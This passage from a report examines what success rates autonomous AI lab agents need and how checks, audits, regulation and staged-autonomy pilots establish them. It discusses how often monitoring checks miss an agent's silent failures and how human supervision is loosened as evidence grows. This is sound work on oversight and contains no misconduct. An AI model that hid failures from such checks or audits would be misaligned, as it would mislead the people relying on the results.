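$$s \le \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At a 50 percent success rate, the second fraction is 1. A tolerance of 1 percent then requires a miss rate of at most about 1 percent, and a tolerance of 5 percent requires one of at most about 5.3 percent.

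The tolerance should depend on how people will use the results. If a study combines ten results and needs a 95 percent chance that all ten are right, only about 0.5 percent of accepted results can be wrong. An agent that succeeds 50 percent of the time would need a check that misses at most one failure in 200.

A tolerance protects the people who use the results, but takes no account of what the results cost to produce. An agent that succeeds once in 100 runs could meet the 1 percent tolerance if its check missed only one failure in 10,000, and the laboratory would pay for about 100 runs per result. It therefore makes sense to apply the cost rule as well and use whichever threshold is higher:

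| Failures the check misses | Success rate needed by the cost rule | Success rate needed for a 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 91% |
| 1% | 36% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 9% |

### How much work a tolerance lets through

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, tested this approach on questions about company financial reports. One question asks how fast a division's service sales grew in the year when its product sales were highest. A small model, GPT-5.4 mini, writes an answer. A stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, scores it from 0 to 1 and suggests corrections, and the two repeat this for up to ten rounds. In the first round, 53.6 percent of answers were correct, close to the success rate of the 50 percent agent considered here. By the tenth round, 88.7 percent were correct.

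A release policy in this study consists of a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. The system releases the first answer that reaches the score in time and passes every other question to a human expert. Cho and Sun compared 30 such policies with a tolerance of 5 percent. Their method has experts judge a sample of answers, rules out any policy that the sample does not show to be within the tolerance, and picks the one that releases the most answers from those that remain. The chance of picking a policy that breaks the tolerance is at most 10 percent. They compared it with a simpler approach, which trusts an answer after several high scores in a row, on 1,000 questions that they had set aside:

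| How the system decides what to release | Questions automated | Released answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy chosen with 1,000 expert judgments | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Policy chosen with 5,000 expert judgments | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 86.9% | 8.2% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | 1.3% | 0% |

The first two rows are averages over 30 repetitions. With 1,000 judgments, the method had too little evidence to approve any policy in 27 repetitions, so it sent every question to an expert. With 5,000, it nearly always chose to release the first answer that got a perfect score within ten rounds. That policy released 250 of the 1,000 answers, and three of those were wrong. The 1.2 percent error rate is well within the tolerance, but it is based on only three errors.

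On a set of harder questions, the same policy had a 1.5 percent error rate in the data used to choose policies, but the method never approved it at a 5 percent tolerance with up to 800 judgments. At a 10 percent tolerance, the method approved the policy in 22 of 30 repetitions and automated 10.6 percent of the questions on average.

If it takes an expert as long to judge an answer as to write one, collecting 5,000 judgments saves expert time overall only after about 20,700 more questions. A bank might reach that number, but few laboratories will run one protocol 20,000 times. Cho and Sun also used the benchmark's answers, corrected against the original reports, instead of live experts. In a laboratory, a reliable judgment may require a second experiment.

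### An error budget for the protocol

The threshold so far applies to whole runs, but a protocol designer also needs to know how reliable each step must be. An error budget takes the failure rate that the laboratory will accept for a whole run and divides it among the steps. If up to 10 percent of 40-step runs may fail, dividing that rate equally allows each step an error rate of about 0.25 percent.

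Equal shares are wasteful because the agent can repair some errors but not others. Suppose, as before, that 12 of the 40 steps use up something irreplaceable. At each of the other 28, a check catches 90 percent of errors and the agent tries again. An error rate of 2 percent at one of these steps leaves an uncorrected error about 0.2 percent of the time, so together they use 5.6 percentage points of the budget. The remaining 4.4 points allow each irreversible step an error rate of only 0.37 percent, less than a fifth of the rate allowed at the other steps.

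The agent should also look for earlier mistakes before it takes an irreversible step. Xu and colleagues' review of laboratory robots treats a diagnostic check as an action with costs of its own, including the risk of changing the sample. (Measuring the purity of RNA can use some of it up.) A check is worth making when

$$\text{chance of an error} \times \text{share of errors it reveals} \times \text{loss avoided} > \text{cost of the check}$$

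For example, a simulation of the robot's program might cost $5 and reveal 80 percent of errors. If the cells and reagents are worth $400, the agent should run the simulation whenever the chance of an error is above 1.6 percent. If the cells come from a biopsy that would cost $20,000 to replace, the threshold is 0.03 percent, so the agent should almost always run it.

The drug-discovery system *Mozi* runs its stages in a fixed order, with tests called quality gates between them, and people step in at the most uncertain decisions. The software also limits each agent's tools by role, so an agent that searches the literature cannot start an expensive simulation. Restrictions like this reduce the harm a failure can do, which lowers the success rate the agent needs.

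*Mozi*'s developers write that their safeguards "completely mitigate error accumulation". A gate can only do that if it never misses an error. Suppose the 40-step protocol has four equally difficult stages, the whole protocol succeeds half the time, and every check misses 10 percent of failures. Repeating a stage or a run after each rejection gives:

| Where the laboratory checks | Accepted results that are wrong | Stages run per accepted result |
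|---|---|---|
| Once, after the last stage | 9.1% | 7.3 |
| After each of the four stages | 7.2% | 4.7 |

The gates save more than a third of the work, but they make the accepted results only slightly more trustworthy. They also work only if there is enough material to repeat a stage. If a person has to approve the work at a gate, the agent is not autonomous in the sense used here, although it may still run the stages between gates alone.

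### Limits in medicine and industry

Clinical laboratories set a limit called total allowable error for each kind of test. It is the largest difference from the true value that still leaves a result fit for its medical use, and it covers both bias (a consistent offset) and random scatter. To judge a method against this limit, laboratories commonly add its bias to 1.65 times its standard deviation. About 95 percent of results have errors within that total. A method that reads 5 percent high, with a standard deviation of 6 percent, has a total error of about 15 percent.

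Such a limit also determines which results count as wrong. If the true change is eightfold and the allowable error is 20 percent, the 6.9-fold result from the over-diluted standards is acceptable, but a fourfold or tenfold result is not. If the biologist only wants to know whether the drug raises the gene's activity at least threefold, all three results give her the right answer. The same agent can therefore have a higher success rate for one purpose than for another.

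Industrial plants use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers estimate how often the danger would arise without the system and how often they can allow it to cause harm. The gap between the two determines a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. For a system that acts only when needed, SIL 1 allows it to fail between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of those times. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. (Rabanser and colleagues list SIL 4 as requiring less than 1 in 100,000, which is stricter than the standard.)

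The check on an agent's results does the same job as the valve, so its miss rate corresponds to how often the valve fails when needed. A miss rate of 1 percent is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If an agent fails half the time and the laboratory can tolerate one silent failure in 2,000 runs, the check may miss one failure in 1,000, which is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 31 percent in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' test, too many to qualify even for SIL 1. This comparison covers only failure rates, and a SIL also requires the system to be developed rigorously.

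### What drug regulators ask of AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a way to assess AI that produces evidence about drugs in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) summarises it as a seven-step process, based on a model's risk, for judging whether the model's output is credible in a specific "context of use". IntuitionLabs' *FDA's AI Guidance* says this risk depends on how much the output influences a decision and on the consequences of that decision. A company would therefore need stronger evidence for a model if its result alone decides a question than if a second experiment will check the result. In June 2026 the agency's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described the guidance as a draft.

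The FDA has since suggested a similar approach for medical devices that use generative AI, rating each device on two scales, how independently it acts and how serious an incorrect output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this idea. Both drafts use the main factors in the cost rule but don't put a value on them.

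The European Union's proposal is stricter. In 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, consulted jointly on a draft *Annex 22*, which would add AI to the guidelines on good manufacturing practice for medicines. The draft covers AI in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It rules out large language models for these uses because the same input might not produce the same output, so an agent built on one could not qualify, however high its success rate.

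For the models it does allow, the draft has a "No decrease" clause, which requires a standard "at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces". The cost rule would allow a cheap agent to be somewhat less reliable than the biologist, but this clause does not. A company would also need to measure how well its staff do the work now. An expert in the process would set the criteria before testing, with different criteria for different kinds of case if necessary. A model with very low confidence might have to answer "undecided".

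A good average success rate could easily hide poor performance on one kind of case. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing incidents. The quality team approved each rating, and only when they looked at several months of ratings together did they notice that one site's incidents were never rated higher than medium. That site did packaging, but the model was trained on data from a site that made sterile products. When it did not find familiar words such as "sterile", it gave a low or medium rating.

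Annex 22 was still a draft on November 4, 2026, when Bhandari's article appeared. The draft had drawn about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final text by the end of the year. The ban on language models may be dropped. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page describes a workshop in the summer of 2026 on whether safeguards could make these models acceptable in critical uses, after the consultation suggested support for the idea. The agency asked experts what evidence would justify relying on the safeguards, and whether some critical decisions should be ruled out because no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough.

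### Three to five nines

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan propose a much higher threshold in *New Paper*, an article about their reliability study. They think agents doing high-stakes autonomous work need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 percent (three to five nines) before their reliability stops being a concern. They present this range as their view and do not derive it from the harm an error would do. They also doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it, because they expect each additional nine to be about as hard to gain as the one before.

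The cost rule shows when such a threshold would be right. Written in terms of failures, it allows a failure rate of up to $(V-C)/(V+K)$. With the same prices as before for everything else, a silent failure would have to cost roughly this much:

| Threshold | No check | Check misses 10% | Check misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | $900,000 | $9 million | $90 million |
| 99.99% | $9 million | $90 million | $900 million |
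| 99.999% | $90 million | $900 million | $9 billion |

If an undetected error in a fold change costs $20,000, requiring 99.9 percent reliability would be excessive, since the threshold is 96 percent even when nobody checks the result. A wrong result that led a company to start a clinical trial of a useless drug could cost many millions. Requiring at least 99.9 percent would then be reasonable if nobody checked the result, but a good check would lower the threshold.

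Making the agent itself that reliable would be very hard. For 99.9 percent of 40-step runs to succeed, it could make only about one error in 40,000 steps, but the robot in *BioAgent* failed about one in 32 tests of single skills. Improving the check may be easier. If the agent succeeds half the time and the check misses one failure in 1,000, 99.9 percent of the results that pass the check will be right.

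Checking the result cannot undo harm done during the run, however, such as an explosion or the loss of a patient's only biopsy. The case for requiring 99.9% to 99.999% reliability is much stronger for actions that could cause such harm. For these, the laboratory needs either an agent that almost never makes a harmful mistake or equipment that blocks the harmful action.

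## Showing that an agent meets a threshold

Twenty successful runs in a row are weaker evidence that an agent meets a laboratory's threshold than they may seem. An agent that fails one run in ten would succeed in all twenty 12 percent of the time.

### How many runs a threshold takes

If an agent's true success rate is $p$ and its runs are independent, the chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $p^n$. To show a success rate of at least 99 percent, the laboratory needs so many clean runs that a worse agent would be unlikely to produce them. Statisticians usually take "unlikely" to mean a chance of 5 percent or less, which they call 95 percent confidence:

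$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1$$

Showing with 95 percent confidence that an agent is at least 99 percent reliable takes 299 runs without a failure. Showing 99.9 percent reliability takes 2,995. In general, after $n$ runs without a failure, the failure rate is probably below roughly $3/n$.

If some runs fail, the laboratory needs more of them to show the same success rate:

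| Success rate to show | Runs with no failures | Runs with one failure | Runs with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The laboratory has to choose a column before it starts. If it plans 299 runs but extends to 473 when it sees one failure, an agent with a success rate of exactly 99 percent has a 7.6 percent overall chance of passing, instead of 5 percent or less.

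Good agents can also fail the test. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, and one at 99.9 percent has a 74 percent chance. If the laboratory instead plans 473 runs and allows one failure, the 99.9 percent agent's chance of passing rises to 92 percent.

A laboratory can afford this many runs when the work is done on a computer. Runs in Koch's computational biology benchmark cost $43 on average. At that rate, 299 runs would cost about $12,900, and 2,995 would cost about $129,000. A laboratory that ran 100 at a time would finish the 299 runs in about a day.

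If a bench protocol takes a week, one robot would need nearly six years for 299 runs and 58 years for 2,995. Ten robots would finish 299 runs in 30 weeks if the laboratory could supply the samples. A year of weekly runs on one robot without a failure would show only that the success rate is at least 94 percent, and by then the laboratory would probably want to use a newer model.

Testing the steps separately doesn't reduce the count. If each of 40 steps has its own reliability and the laboratory tests each one $n$ times, the chance of no failures is $(r_1 r_2 \cdots r_{40})^n$, which is $P^n$ again, so every step still needs 299 clean tests. Separate tests may be quicker to arrange than whole runs, but they miss failures in the handover between steps, such as those of the *BioAgent* robot.

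For a slow protocol, it may be more practical to accept a less reliable agent and use a more reliable check. Five runs without a failure are enough to show a success rate of at least 50 percent. If 99 percent of accepted results are to be right, an agent at that level needs a check that misses no more than about 1 percent of failures. To show a miss rate that low, the check must catch all of 299 failures, but a person can create these deliberately instead of waiting for the agent to produce them.

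### Why METR stops at 80 percent

METR does not report 99 percent horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend much more on choices of method and on any broken tasks in the suite.

Thomas Kwa, who led the original study, puts the requirement at about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, close to the 299 calculated above. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks. The tasks need to be diverse because a narrow set could leave out the kind of task the agent fails at in real use. Kwa also wants far fewer than 1 percent of the tasks to be mislabelled or unfair. If 2 percent were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98 percent, and the estimated 99 percent horizon of every model would be zero.

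Running the same tasks more often is a poor substitute. METR runs each task six times, so 50 tasks would supply 300 runs. But repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way. With GPT-5's split into thirds (always solved, never solved and mixed), two thirds of the variation in results lies between tasks. If the mixed third succeed half the time, the 300 runs then carry as much information about the average success rate as

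$$\frac{300}{1 + 5 \times \tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 69$$

independent ones.

### When the right answer is uncertain

The labelling problem is worse in science, because the reference answer may also be wrong. If 1 percent of the reference answers in a 299-run test are wrong, a perfect agent has only a 5 percent chance of being marked correct on every run. Counting a failure as a success is more dangerous. This will happen if the reference measurement relies on the same unstable gene as the agent, because the two will agree on a wrong fold change.

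The A-Lab's record shows how much uncertain results can change a success rate. According to Xu and colleagues' review of laboratory robots, the amended account reports success with 36 of 57 target compounds instead of 41 of 58, and a 2026 correction marks four other reported successes as inconclusive. The success rate is therefore 63 percent if all four count as failures and 70 percent if all count as successes. Closing that gap would take a better way of identifying the compounds, since no number of extra runs would do it.

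Human judges also disagree with one another. Utah has let the company Doctronic test an AI that renews existing prescriptions, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the first five months. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals that the AI recommended. When a physician wanted more information instead, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97 percent of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. But only the disagreements got a second review, which could therefore only raise the figure, and a second physician might have disagreed with some of the first physicians' approvals. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. If a threshold required 99 percent agreement with a single physician, another physician might not meet it.

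A laboratory can avoid part of the problem by testing the agent on samples prepared so that the right answer is already known, such as two mixtures, one containing eight times as much of the target as the other. It should also count inconclusive results separately, because dropping them would leave the hard cases out of the success rate.

### Evidence that does not transfer

A record of 299 clean runs applies only to the setup in which the agent was tested. Xu and colleagues write in their review that an error rate describes "one task, tool set and escalation policy", where the escalation policy is the rule for when the agent stops and asks a person. An error rate measured with someone there to answer the agent's questions would not hold when the agent works overnight by itself.

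The model and the instrument also belong on the list. The same robot movement can deliver different amounts on different equipment, and even one pipette behaves differently with different liquids. According to the review, standard air-displacement pipettes are no longer accurate or precise above 100 centipoise, about a hundred times the viscosity of water. A robot tuned with automatic weighing reduced the error to 5 percent for liquids more than twelve times that viscosity, but only on the pipettes tested, and the result depended on the volume. Successful runs with watery samples are therefore weak evidence that a protocol with a syrupy reagent will work.

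Runs on one arrangement may also not be fully independent. Suppose an agent always fails with one reagent lot in 20 and always succeeds with the rest. If all 299 test runs use a single lot, there is a 95 percent chance that every run will succeed, although the agent's success rate over all lots is only 95 percent. The review warns that, for learned systems generally, test runs that share a batch or apparatus with the training runs also share its preparation, calibration and drift. It recommends holding back a whole batch or apparatus for the test. For the qPCR protocol, that means spreading the runs over different cell batches, reagent lots and days, even if this takes longer.

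After a model update, earlier runs no longer show that the agent meets the threshold, because the model making the decisions has changed. The laboratory should have a person approve the work again until tests show that the new version meets the threshold. It can start with less expensive tests, such as simulated robot runs and saved datasets with known answers. The laboratory should follow the same procedure when it changes the harness or the model used in the check, and it needs to record which versions produced each result so that it notices these changes.

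Showing that a new version of an agent is as good as the old one can take more runs than testing the new version against the threshold. For a move to a new apparatus, laboratory or protocol version, the review recommends fixing in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, then testing whether the results agree within that margin. It adds that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. When both versions succeed about 99 percent of the time, it takes roughly 1,200 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the new one is less than a percentage point worse. A fresh test against the threshold needs only 299 runs, all without a failure.

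Comparing the measured values takes far fewer runs. If fold changes scatter by 10 percent from run to run and the laboratory will accept a 10 percent shift in the average, about 18 runs of each version are enough. This comparison would reveal that the new model consistently uses a different cutoff or reference gene, but probably not a mistake that happens once in a hundred runs.

### Measuring the miss rate in use

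The miss rate of a check is harder to measure than the success rate, because missed failures look like good results. The most direct method is to plant errors and count how many the check catches. Xu and colleagues' review proposes scoring a check by the share of truly invalid records that it rejects; the miss rate is the remaining share. The review's other score, overall agreement with the truth, can mislead on its own. If only 1 percent of records are invalid, a check that accepts everything is right 99 percent of the time and misses every failure.

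A planted error should count only if it would spoil the result by criteria fixed beforehand. Adding 1 percent too much water to a dilution may not matter, in which case a check that lets it through has not failed. The planted errors should also resemble those the agent makes. Catching 299 out of 299 reused pipette tips would show a miss rate below 1 percent for reused tips, but not for errors involving reference genes. A laboratory can take realistic examples from its own past failures, although these include only the errors that somebody noticed. It also has to record what it planted and delete the affected results to avoid contaminating its data.

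Samples with known answers test the agent and the check together. The laboratory places them among the ordinary samples under ordinary labels, so that neither the agent nor the check can treat them differently. If the agent reports a known eightfold difference as 6.9-fold and the check accepts it, the laboratory has found a silent failure without having to predict its cause. But a prepared mixture of DNA tests only the later stages of the protocol. To test RNA extraction and the choice of reference gene, the laboratory needs cells that someone has already measured carefully.

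Repeating a run gives an estimate of an agent's error rate even when the correct results are unknown. If two runs disagree on 10 percent of samples, and wrong results never match, about 5 percent of the results are wrong. That figure is a minimum, because comparing the runs doesn't reveal mistakes the agent makes in both.

A person who audits results at random can find errors of any kind, provided her method is more reliable than the agent's. Suppose the agent runs the 40-step measurement 1,000 times in a year, and the check accepts 510 results and rejects 490. A biologist picks 100 of the accepted results at random, repeats each measurement on stored cells from the same batch, and finds that two were wrong.

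Her best estimate is that 2 percent of the accepted results are wrong, or about ten of the 510. With only 100 audits, the true rate could be as high as 6.2 percent, which would be 31 results. If all 490 rejected runs were real failures, the check missed about 10 of 500, a miss rate of 2 percent that could be as high as 6 percent. (She would have to audit some rejected runs too, to find out how many good results the check throws away.)

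The audit can't show whether the agent meets a tolerance of 1 percent, because even if exactly 1 percent of accepted results were wrong, she would find two or more errors in 100 audits about a quarter of the time. She would need 299 audits without an error to show that the agent and its check meet the tolerance in general, but only 200 to show it for this year's 510 results, because each audit leaves one fewer of them unchecked.

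The 100 audits take five hours each, or 500 hours in total, which is a fifth of the time she would have needed to make all 510 measurements herself. Reading the agent's logs is much quicker but catches fewer failures, because some don't show up in the logs. She would also have to read each log from the beginning, since half of the errors in Wang and colleagues' failed runs occurred at least two thirds of the run's length before the failure became visible.

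Whichever method the auditor uses, she should choose the sample at random. If she inspects only the results the agent marks as doubtful, she may find more errors per hour, but she learns nothing about errors in the results it reports with confidence.

### Staged autonomy in Utah

A laboratory can also gather evidence while the agent does useful work, loosening supervision as the record grows. Utah is trying this with patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state approved a system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), the system uses facial photographs and structured clinical data to choose only from preapproved options for the skin, and it does not handle severe acne.

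| Patients | Physicians' role | Failure rate that a spotless record would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Above 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Review every case afterwards | Above 0.6% |
| After that | Review a sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

Accounts of the later reviews differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as promising reviews at least weekly in the second stage, and then a 10 percent sample each month plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

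To move up a stage, the system needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as 90 percent. The second condition would probably miss rare harm. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 would not appear among the first 100 patients 90 percent of the time, or among the first 500 patients 61 percent of the time. Showing that serious reactions affect no more than one patient in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without an event. The safety of the early stages therefore depends mostly on the choice of a mild condition and a short list of treatments, which is a sensible way to begin with so little evidence.

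The pilot's agreement, Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months and requires any amendment to the company's plan and safety protocol to be in writing and signed by all parties. A laboratory could require the same for a change of model. Progress may be slow. Seven months into its own pilot, Doctronic was still in the first phase, with doctors in the loop.

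Staging has to work differently for a laboratory protocol than for acne prescribing. A physician can assess a proposed acne treatment in minutes by looking at it alongside the photographs. Nobody can judge a finished fold change that way, so reviewing every case afterwards would mean repeating many measurements. Approving each step as it happens is easier, but it makes the agent look better than it is. Whenever a biologist corrects a step, the agent continues from a state it would not have reached alone, so if the run succeeds, the success is partly hers. The laboratory should therefore record what the agent was about to do before each correction and count every corrected run as a failure.
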